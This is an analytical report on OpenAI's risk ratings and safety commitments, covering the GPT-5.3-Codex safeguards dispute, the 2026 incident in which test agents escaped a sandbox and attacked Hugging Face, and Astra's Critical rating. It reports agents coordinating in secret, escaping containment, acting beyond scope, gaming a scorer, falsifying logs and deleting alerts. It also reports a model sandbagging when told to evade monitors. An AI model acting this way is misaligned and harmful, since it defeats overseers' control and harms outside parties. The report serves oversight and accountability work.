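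OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and a safeguard against a particular risk has no purpose if that risk cannot arise. OpenAI also did not invent the ambiguity to excuse the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from when the framework was new, raised the possibility that the misalignment safeguards applied only with long-range autonomy and concluded that "it's not clear". Its author was a harsh critic of the company, so this is good evidence that a careful reader could be unsure.

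Other parts of the framework support the Midas Project's reading. An appendix lists five claims that can help show that OpenAI's misalignment safeguards are good enough. The first is that the model cannot act autonomously, which evaluations of long-range autonomy could establish. If the duty covered only autonomous models, that claim could never apply. The framework also already calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any area, so on OpenAI's reading the instruction for cybersecurity adds little.

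Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were unambiguous. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's account, Gallagher writes that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed. On balance the text supports them, but not so clearly that OpenAI must have come up with its reading after the fact. OpenAI has a weaker answer to the Midas Project's other point, that it should have clarified the rule before the release, because it knew of the ambiguity by then and the framework includes a procedure for amendments.

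### The second condition as a hidden rating

On OpenAI's reading, High cybersecurity is two levels, one for models with long-range autonomy and one for models without it. OpenAI therefore has to assess a model's autonomy as well as its hacking ability, and in February it had much less to base the autonomy assessment on. It had three tests with thresholds for hacking ability. For autonomy, it acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It published no TerminalBench score in the system card. Its framework didn't require one, because OpenAI promises to publish evaluations of its three main risk areas, and autonomy is only a "Research Category".

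OpenAI also reversed the burden of proof between the two assessments. It applied the High level because it could not rule it out, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy. The two readings lead to different results only when the evidence on autonomy is unclear.

| Evidence on long-range autonomy | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading, as it applied it |
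|---|---|---|
| The model has it | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Tests cannot settle the matter | Safeguards required | No safeguards required |
| Tests show that the model lacks it | OpenAI can meet the duty by documenting this | No safeguards required |

A company without a good test will usually be in the middle row. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI was in that row because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, so OpenAI could not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the necessary autonomy. If OpenAI had kept its reading of the clause but treated autonomy as it treated hacking ability, it would have had to rule out autonomy before omitting the safeguards.

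An unstated condition is harder to check than a formal exception. NASA needed a signed waiver to fly a booster joint that fell short of the rules for its category. OpenAI interpreted its requirement as not applying, so it saw no need for a waiver, and outsiders learned of that judgement from a note deep in the system card.

The company also had a commercial interest in the result. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But such pressure has more effect when the judgement does not rest on a fixed test with a published pass mark.

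A second condition can still be sensible. A model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to escape from a company's computers, and safeguards against its escape would take staff time and computing power for little benefit. But for the condition to be as reliable as the main rating, OpenAI would need to give it its own threshold and tests, and to state whether an unclear result counts as meeting it.

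### What evidence would show long-range autonomy

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient to cause a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The model must also be able to deceive people if the plan requires it. A model could work alone on ordinary programming for a day without meeting this definition.

Irregular's results supported OpenAI's conclusion. The model failed every challenge in the multi-stage benchmark. It often gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, and the testers had to make it continue. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours on difficult hacking tasks, and OpenAI itself wrote in the system card that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

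In one of those tests, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms, found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had told it to attack the network, so the episode is not evidence of intent to escape. But getting past monitoring is the ability that the disputed clause describes. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, noted that its greater skill at sabotage could weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI's defence was largely such an argument. Apollo's tasks were short, however, and did not show whether the model could hide sabotage under realistic monitoring. OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy was plausible, but this evidence could not rule autonomy out.

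Short tests are a poor guide to long tasks because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose that one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, and that neither can recover from a mistake. On a task of ten steps their success rates are

0.99¹⁰ = 90% and 0.999¹⁰ = 99%,

and on a task of 100 steps they are

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% and 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90%.

The two models look similar on the short task, but only the second can be expected to finish the long one. Real models can sometimes notice and fix their errors, so a good test has to be long enough to also measure how well they recover.

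Better evidence would come from runs lasting days against a defended network with no human help. Testers could record how often the model completed the whole attack, how often it stalled, and whether it could talk a person into giving it access. They would need to decide in advance what success rate would count as autonomy and what rate would be low enough to rule it out.

Internal use can reveal problems that tests miss, but only once the model is already in use. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new evaluations and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. If a company instead waits for large-scale use to reveal autonomy before adding safeguards, the model will already have had the chance to misbehave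 that the safeguards were meant to remove.

Later that month, after OpenAI models had broken into another company, the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that they had operated independently for days. Their conduct makes the same defence much harder to use for these newer models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

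### Similar disputes at xAI and Google

Other developers have argued that a rule in their policy did not cover a release. Gallagher describes a rule at xAI against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a model that acts on its own.

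Google had promised to run new risk evaluations when an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the release, then added that it had done further safety evaluations. The accounts of both cases come from the Midas Project, which made the accusations, and Google's later answer may mean that it did the necessary evaluations but didn't publish them.

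### Official responses and changes of wording

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases the model.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its official policy under the Californian law. The framework's "Tier 2" repeats the old description of High cybersecurity almost word for word, but OpenAI attaches no particular safeguards to the tier. It promises to tailor its measures to each model and to keep the remaining risk acceptable. A critic would struggle to bring a complaint like the Midas Project's under this framework, because it contains no specific duty for the tier for OpenAI to breach.

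OpenAI announced a revision to the Preparedness Framework in August but has not yet published the clearer wording it promised, so the disputed clause remains as the company wrote it in April 2025. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing and close monitoring as the company's approach to internal use.

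## The Hugging Face intrusion: OpenAI underestimated its own models

In July 2026, five months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI lost control of models it was testing. Hundreds of AI agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own with software tools, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two models took part. OpenAI had rated one, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, but has never published a rating for the other, an internal research model. Critics argued that the internal model, and perhaps both, had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development.

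### Events and decisions, May to July

In June and July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. But the agents could install software from an internal package server, which could reach the internet. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described how agents came to use the server to get online and to leave messages for one another.

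| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the server during training runs | Reported no response at this stage |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the test was not required |
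| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the break-in, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Did not notice |
| 9 July | Took control of a machine that hosted a sandbox | Published its safety report on GPT-5.6, with Sol rated High |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
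| 16–17 July | | Contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, after it announced an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Announced that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the internal model |

The repair in early July closed the routes that responders had found, but agents found another within about a day of the restart. The alert on 19 July concerned a break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected it with Hugging Face only the next day, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked the company about them. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, cut the agents off and told the public. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue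 AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

### What METR found in the agents' messages

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. OpenAI had meant every agent to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

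Impossible tasks drove much of this. ExploitGym's creators estimate that nobody can exploit 30–40% of its target programs in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Compared with the other 700 tasks, an unsolved task was

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47

times as likely to come up.

Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI (2026) had at first said that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions.

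The agents had instructions to use only the flaw named in the task. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but then joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. A few agents refused. Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this technique.

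The investigators had good evidence of what the agents did, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It paid the investigators no fee but gave them about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators could not run the internal model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They did not assess whether either model had reached the Critical risk level.

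### Two models and one published rating

Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on Sol. OpenAI described the internal model as similar in scale to Sol and trained to be more persistent and better at working with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it, and OpenAI did not plan to release it.

OpenAI's technical report gives no risk level for the internal model. On 28 July, the company promised to take the incident to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework, but it has not published a resulting rating. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed "previous models", including Sol, at High, but did not make clear whether these included the internal model. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports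 that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. The internal model was therefore either High or unrated when it broke out.

The break-out happened while OpenAI was measuring the model's hacking ability, the kind of evidence used to set a risk rating. A developer has to choose the precautions for such a test before it knows the result, so it needs a provisional rating based on earlier models and how the new one differs from them. OpenAI has not said that it made one for the internal model.

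OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained why Sol was rated High. In testing, Sol found flaws and built parts of attacks, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened (well-defended) target by itself. For example, it never produced a full working attack on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. OpenAI cautioned that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

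The intrusion is weak evidence against Sol's rating. One Sol agent repeated an attack that an internal-model agent had already worked out, and ran commands on a Hugging Face server, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to go much further. Other Sol agents used login credentials from the message board or the internet, and copied some private data. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that can supply parts of an attack. The case for a Critical rating rests mostly on what the internal model did, since it devised and carried out the main attack.

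### The Critical threshold, phrase by phrase

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two tests. The first is that the model can, without human help, find flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is that the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

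| Requirement | Facts that fit | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Agents used several unknown flaws at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Very little |
| "All severity levels" | Some of the flaws gave agents control of servers | Agents may not have shown the most severe kinds |
| "Many" systems | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers | All 41 belonged to one company, and the new flaws were in a few products |
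| "Hardened" | OpenAI used this word for the environments that the agents attacked | Agents got their first access with credentials that users had exposed online |
| "Real-world critical systems" | Agents attacked systems in live use | Hugging Face is not a hospital, a bank or a power grid |
| No human intervention | Nobody directed the attack | Very little |
| Second test: a new attack from a general goal | Agents chose the target, planned the attack and gained administrator access | The result depends on "hardened", and on whether the work of many agents counts as one model's ability |

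Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said a plain reading of the policy suggested it had. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. All three were relying on OpenAI's first disclosures, a month before its technical report. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about the rating.

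Johnston also identified the best argument on the other side, which is that "all severity levels" might require a flaw of the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. Agents did use a flaw of that type inside OpenAI on 19 July, but it was already public, so it was not a zero-day.

OpenAI's case is also helped by its statement that a High model may be able to develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems. Finding new flaws in such a system is therefore compatible with High. The first Critical test requires attacks of "all severity levels" on "many" systems, and the public evidence does not show that the internal model met either requirement.

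The second test contains neither phrase, and the facts fit it much better. The agents' general goal was to score well on ExploitGym. Nobody suggested Hugging Face as a target, yet they got out of OpenAI's sandbox, found a way into Hugging Face's systems and, in under 13 hours, went from running commands in one part of those systems to having administrator access across several clusters. The main doubt is whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. OpenAI concluded that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". If OpenAI said Hugging Face's defences had been weak, it would undermine this conclusion and invite questions about why its own test environment had also failed.

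Although the threshold describes a model, the work that hundreds of agents pooled in July is relevant to it, because anyone with enough computing power can run hundreds of copies of a model, and a serious attacker would have every reason to. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents had together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. An assessment that tests each copy separately is therefore a form of weak elicitation, since it leaves out some of what the model can do.

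The internal model probably met the second test, though not clearly enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI has treated other models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, which supports treating this one the same way. It also stopped developing the internal model, as its policy requires for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but it did not say that the model was Critical.

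If High was the correct level, the Critical threshold may be too high. When the policy was new, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the Critical threshold for hacking "sounds extremely high". A model that can break into another company without instructions seems dangerous enough to need safeguards during development, whether or not it can find flaws of every severity.

### Was the ability foreseeable?

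The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' ability should not have been a surprise. It cited several independent tests of hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, in attacks that would require several working days from human experts. Irregular had seen Sol find new flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Epoch's own index of hacking ability showed Sol and Anthropic's Mythos far above the earlier trend.

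Epoch wrote with hindsight, but it relied on evidence from before the intrusion. Although that evidence concerned Sol rather than the internal model, OpenAI had reason to expect at least as much from a model of similar size with extra training in persistence and teamwork. The simulated networks are a weaker guide because they may have been easier to attack than a real company's systems. After the intrusion, OpenAI wrote that the incident implied such "theoretical capabilities" also applied in real-world settings.

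A model that can attack a company won't necessarily do so. Epoch argued only that the ability was predictable, and said that the exact details would have been hard to foresee. There had also been some warning about what models were inclined to do. The UK institute had described a model that, when accidentally given an impossible hacking task, tried to get into the testing infrastructure and set off a security alert. OpenAI's system card reported that GPT-5.6 rarely went beyond users' requests, but did so more often than its predecessor. More direct evidence came from OpenAI's training runs in May, when agents had already used the package server to get online.

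### Which safeguards were missing, and why

OpenAI gave the agents in these tests much less protection than it gives its public products. The models' risk level explains only part of the difference.

| Safeguard | Why it was missing or failed | Would a Critical rating have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and refusals for hacking requests | OpenAI turned them off to measure the models' full ability | Probably not, because the test needed them off |
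| Cautious standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions | OpenAI did not extend these from its products to all internal tests | Probably |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | OpenAI did not run it on these tests | Probably |
| Isolation from the internet | Agents found unknown flaws in the package server | Perhaps, if it had led OpenAI to remove the server |
| Response to early warnings | Staff judged them too mild, and leaders lacked information | Only indirectly |

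Underestimating the model most clearly hurt OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable models, which takes considerable computing power.

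Pachocki's explanation does not mention a formal rating. Staff may have just had a low opinion of the model's abilities, which would have had the same effect as a low rating but left no document for anyone to challenge. OpenAI also gave a more ordinary reason in its technical report, which was that its monitoring had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research. Both explanations could be true, because a company that expected a model to attack its systems would have monitored it in research too.

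Some of the gaps were also allowed under the High rating, because only a Critical rating triggers further safeguards during development. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards against a High model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, subject to the February dispute over long-range autonomy. It is unclear whether the July tests were large-scale, because few employees used the internal model but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it and other models.

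The failure of the sandbox had more to do with security engineering. OpenAI had given many research tasks the same login details for the package server, which made it easier for agents to find one another. The agents then used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. A company can rate a model correctly and still build a sandbox with an unknown flaw. Monitoring matters because it can reveal an escape that the sandbox fails to prevent.

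### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have stopped the agents?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) argued that the safeguards on the company's public products would have made such an attack much less likely. In a new evaluation, ChatGPT's standing instructions and software cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. When OpenAI ran its automatic review on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

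Wijk and colleagues did not test these claims, but thought that the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI could not have used the filters in this test, because they would have flagged the ExploitGym tasks themselves as unsafe. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring using what it knew about the incident, which makes it easier to catch the same events. A fairer trial would use a kind of misbehaviour that the monitoring's designers had not seen.

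A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when a company runs thousands of agents. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of attacking the infrastructure around it, and that better instructions cut this to 0.01%. The expected number of attackers falls from 100 to one. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

These figures are invented, and a lone attacker would achieve less than hundreds of cooperating agents would. But in July a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours.

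The claim about monitoring is more convincing, because OpenAI could have monitored the agents without interfering with the test. But monitoring only helps if people act on the alerts, and OpenAI had received an alert two weeks before the breach.

### On-call staff let the test continue

Companies rate incidents as well as models. When an alert arrives, someone has to decide how much harm the event could cause and whether to stop it. An incident rated too low, like a model rated too low, doesn't get the response it needs.

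On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before and kept using it until 4 July.

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. One plausible explanation is that scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking. If staff assumed that the sandboxes would contain the agents, they would have seen little to worry about, just as an MCAS failure looked minor to engineers who assumed that pilots would correct it. But the agents were using a shared server to get into the network, so the sandboxes were already failing to contain them.

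OpenAI treated the incident of 5 July more seriously and took the server offline the same day, but it still handled the problem mainly as a flaw in the server. Staff fixed the flaw, reported it to the server's maker and restarted the tests two days later. They had not found out why the agents had attacked the server or whether they would try again. NASA had made a similar mistake in 1983, when it closed an inquiry into foam loss by repairing the damaged orbiter.

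The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Other employees had seen agents using one in late May, and on-call staff had identified one on 27 June, eight days before the July response began. Vaughan described information getting lost between layers of NASA in much the same way. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its public summary the same day that they "should have".

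Pausing a test usually does little harm compared with missing an escape. If an escape is 500 times as harmful as a day's pause, a pause is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.2% chance of preventing an escape. Staff who stop a test only when they are fairly sure something is wrong will therefore stop too few tests.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing severity levels for incidents, each with a required response. It plans to cover signs such as attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which were present on 27 June. These rules should mean that staff wrongly dismiss fewer alerts, but only if OpenAI classes the right events as most severe.

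### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two general state laws. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act to end a public nuisance, which is a condition that harms or endangers the community. The state wants the court to impose civil penalties, restrict OpenAI's future conduct and make the company remove the danger.

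California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public with assurances about secure sandboxes and robust monitoring. It blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

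Neither law requires the state to prove that OpenAI chose the wrong risk level. A court could find that the company's precautions were inadequate for a High model, or for a model with no rating. The warnings of May, June and early July may therefore matter more in the case than the wording of the Critical threshold. They support the claim that OpenAI had reason to expect another escape. They are weaker evidence that anyone expected an attack on another company by hundreds of cooperating agents, which OpenAI attributed to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

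Some of the state's claims are open to dispute. California writes in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert came first, on 19 July, and the conversation with Hugging Face then revealed the connection. California also writes that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number alone does not show how serious the other cases were, and California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide the details needed to judge them.

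OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If other labs have had similar escapes, that weakens the argument that OpenAI's culture was the special cause, but it does not answer the complaint that OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers.

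## Astra: what moving up to Critical required and cost

OpenAI has never published a rating for the internal model that led the July attack on Hugging Face, but it publicly rated its next model, Astra, which took no part in the attack. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before, so the 27 days from announcement to release are the best record of what moving up to Critical requires of a company.

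### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day. It then gathered more evidence, including Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

A perfect score on that test is weaker evidence than it looks because the flaws were already public, so Astra's training data might have included descriptions of them, a problem that testers call contamination. OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with much less output. The test was small, but during it Astra also found two flaws that were new to the software's maintainers, and so could not have come from its training data,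 and used them in an attack.

In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from all this that the model was Critical.

The wording of the threshold left some room to keep Astra at High. One of the two tests for Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described attacks on only a few, so it could have waited for more successful attacks before raising the rating. Instead, it assumed that Astra's skill would carry over to other well-defended systems, which is reasonable because Astra had succeeded against two quite different kinds of target.

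### What changed, and how much of it depended on the rating

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and requires development to halt until the company has specified them. When the policy was new, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI listed its first controls in the announcement of 7 August and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. How long each project stayed paused therefore depended on a standard that OpenAI had just written.

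OpenAI introduced other measures in the same weeks, and some of them would have applied to a High model too.

| Measure | Reason OpenAI gave | Would a High rating have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | To strengthen its research systems after the July intrusion | Probably not |
| Hold on the largest planned training run, until 28 August | The run needed a safer and more secure environment | Unclear |
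| Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools | The model was at least as capable as Sol | No |
| Monitoring of all other tool use by Astra | Astra might be Critical | Yes |
| Strictest isolation for all work with Astra | Astra might be Critical | Partly, because all hacking-related work needed it |
| Limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities | Attackers might misuse them | Partly, because OpenAI already restricted some uses at High |

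In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It often uses tools while it learns, so a model that is good at hacking can do damage before its release.

To isolate this work, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for model-written code and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also divided its network so that a break-in at one service would not by itself open a route to the internet. In July, agents had gained such a route through a shared package server. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

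OpenAI also trained Astra to resist misuse. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This would not stop a patient attacker by itself. If someone made 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would get past the refusals is

1 − 0.915²⁰ = 83%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals, but the figure helps to explain why it also limited access.

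The company's tests of Astra's own conduct were encouraging. It gave each model the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

However, OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide something, so they do not show that it would do this unprompted. But a model that can conceal a deliberate failure could lead its developer to give it too low a risk level.

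### Computing power, delay and the temptation to rate low

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output. With a fixed supply of computing power, the company could therefore do only

1 ÷ 1.2 = 83%

as much monitored work as before. The cost varies a great deal between workloads, and the estimate does not apply to the rest of the computing in a training run. If inference made up half of a run, monitoring would add about 10% to the whole.

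The cost of the delays is harder to estimate. Fortune (2026) reported that the two-week halt was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. In mid-August a significant number of projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and on 1 September OpenAI was holding back some smaller training runs. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It had not announced a release date for Astra before the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how many days of sales it lost.

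The delays continued after August. On 29 September, *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its latest models after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

A pause puts a lab at a greater disadvantage when its competitors keep going. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has since described its pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

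These burdens are direct evidence that a developer has a reason to under-rate its models. Only burdens that a lower rating would avoid add to that incentive, so the two-week pause and much of the spending on monitoring probably don't count. A High rating would still have spared OpenAI the extra monitoring of Astra, some of the isolation work and access limits, and perhaps part of the delay to its largest training run.

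In the invented example at the start, a company that paid 20 units for safeguards and bore 100 units of the possible harm gained from rating up only if the model had more than a 20% chance of belonging in the higher level. If delay and monitoring raised the bill to 30 units, the cut-off would rise to

30 ÷ 100 = 30%.

At 100 units, the company would gain nothing from rating up even if it were certain that the model belonged there.

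### Why OpenAI rated up anyway

OpenAI had that incentive in August and still chose the higher level before it was sure. It published the finding within a day and delayed its own work. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had not been released, so few outsiders could have challenged a High rating.

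This is good evidence that a safety policy can lead a company to act against its short-term interest, but weaker evidence that the company would do the same in a closer case. Astra's results were strong, and a High rating would have been hard to defend once customers started using the model. A Critical rating is also publicity for a model's capabilities, and OpenAI could still sell Astra within four weeks.

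The July intrusion had also given OpenAI more reason to avoid rating a model too low. The company had admitted less than three weeks earlier that its models had broken into another company, and a second incident with a model it had underrated would have done much more damage to its reputation. In the terms of the invented example, this lowered OpenAI's cut-off for rating up.

OpenAI's statements differ on how much the July intrusion contributed to the new safeguards and the slowdown. It told reporters on 18 August that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underscored the urgency. In a post the same day, it named both the intrusion and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the intrusion to strengthen its systems. An unnamed source told Axios that the intrusion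 had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

The July intrusion probably had little effect on the rating, because the rating rests on tests of a different model whose results closely match the wording of the threshold. The intrusion did much more to cause the pause and the work on isolation. It also gave OpenAI a reason to monitor models below Critical, which its policy had not clearly required.

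### The burden on legitimate defenders

Finding a flaw to repair it involves much the same work as finding one to attack, so safeguards against attackers also hinder defenders. OpenAI at first offered Astra's advanced security abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive work. It acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

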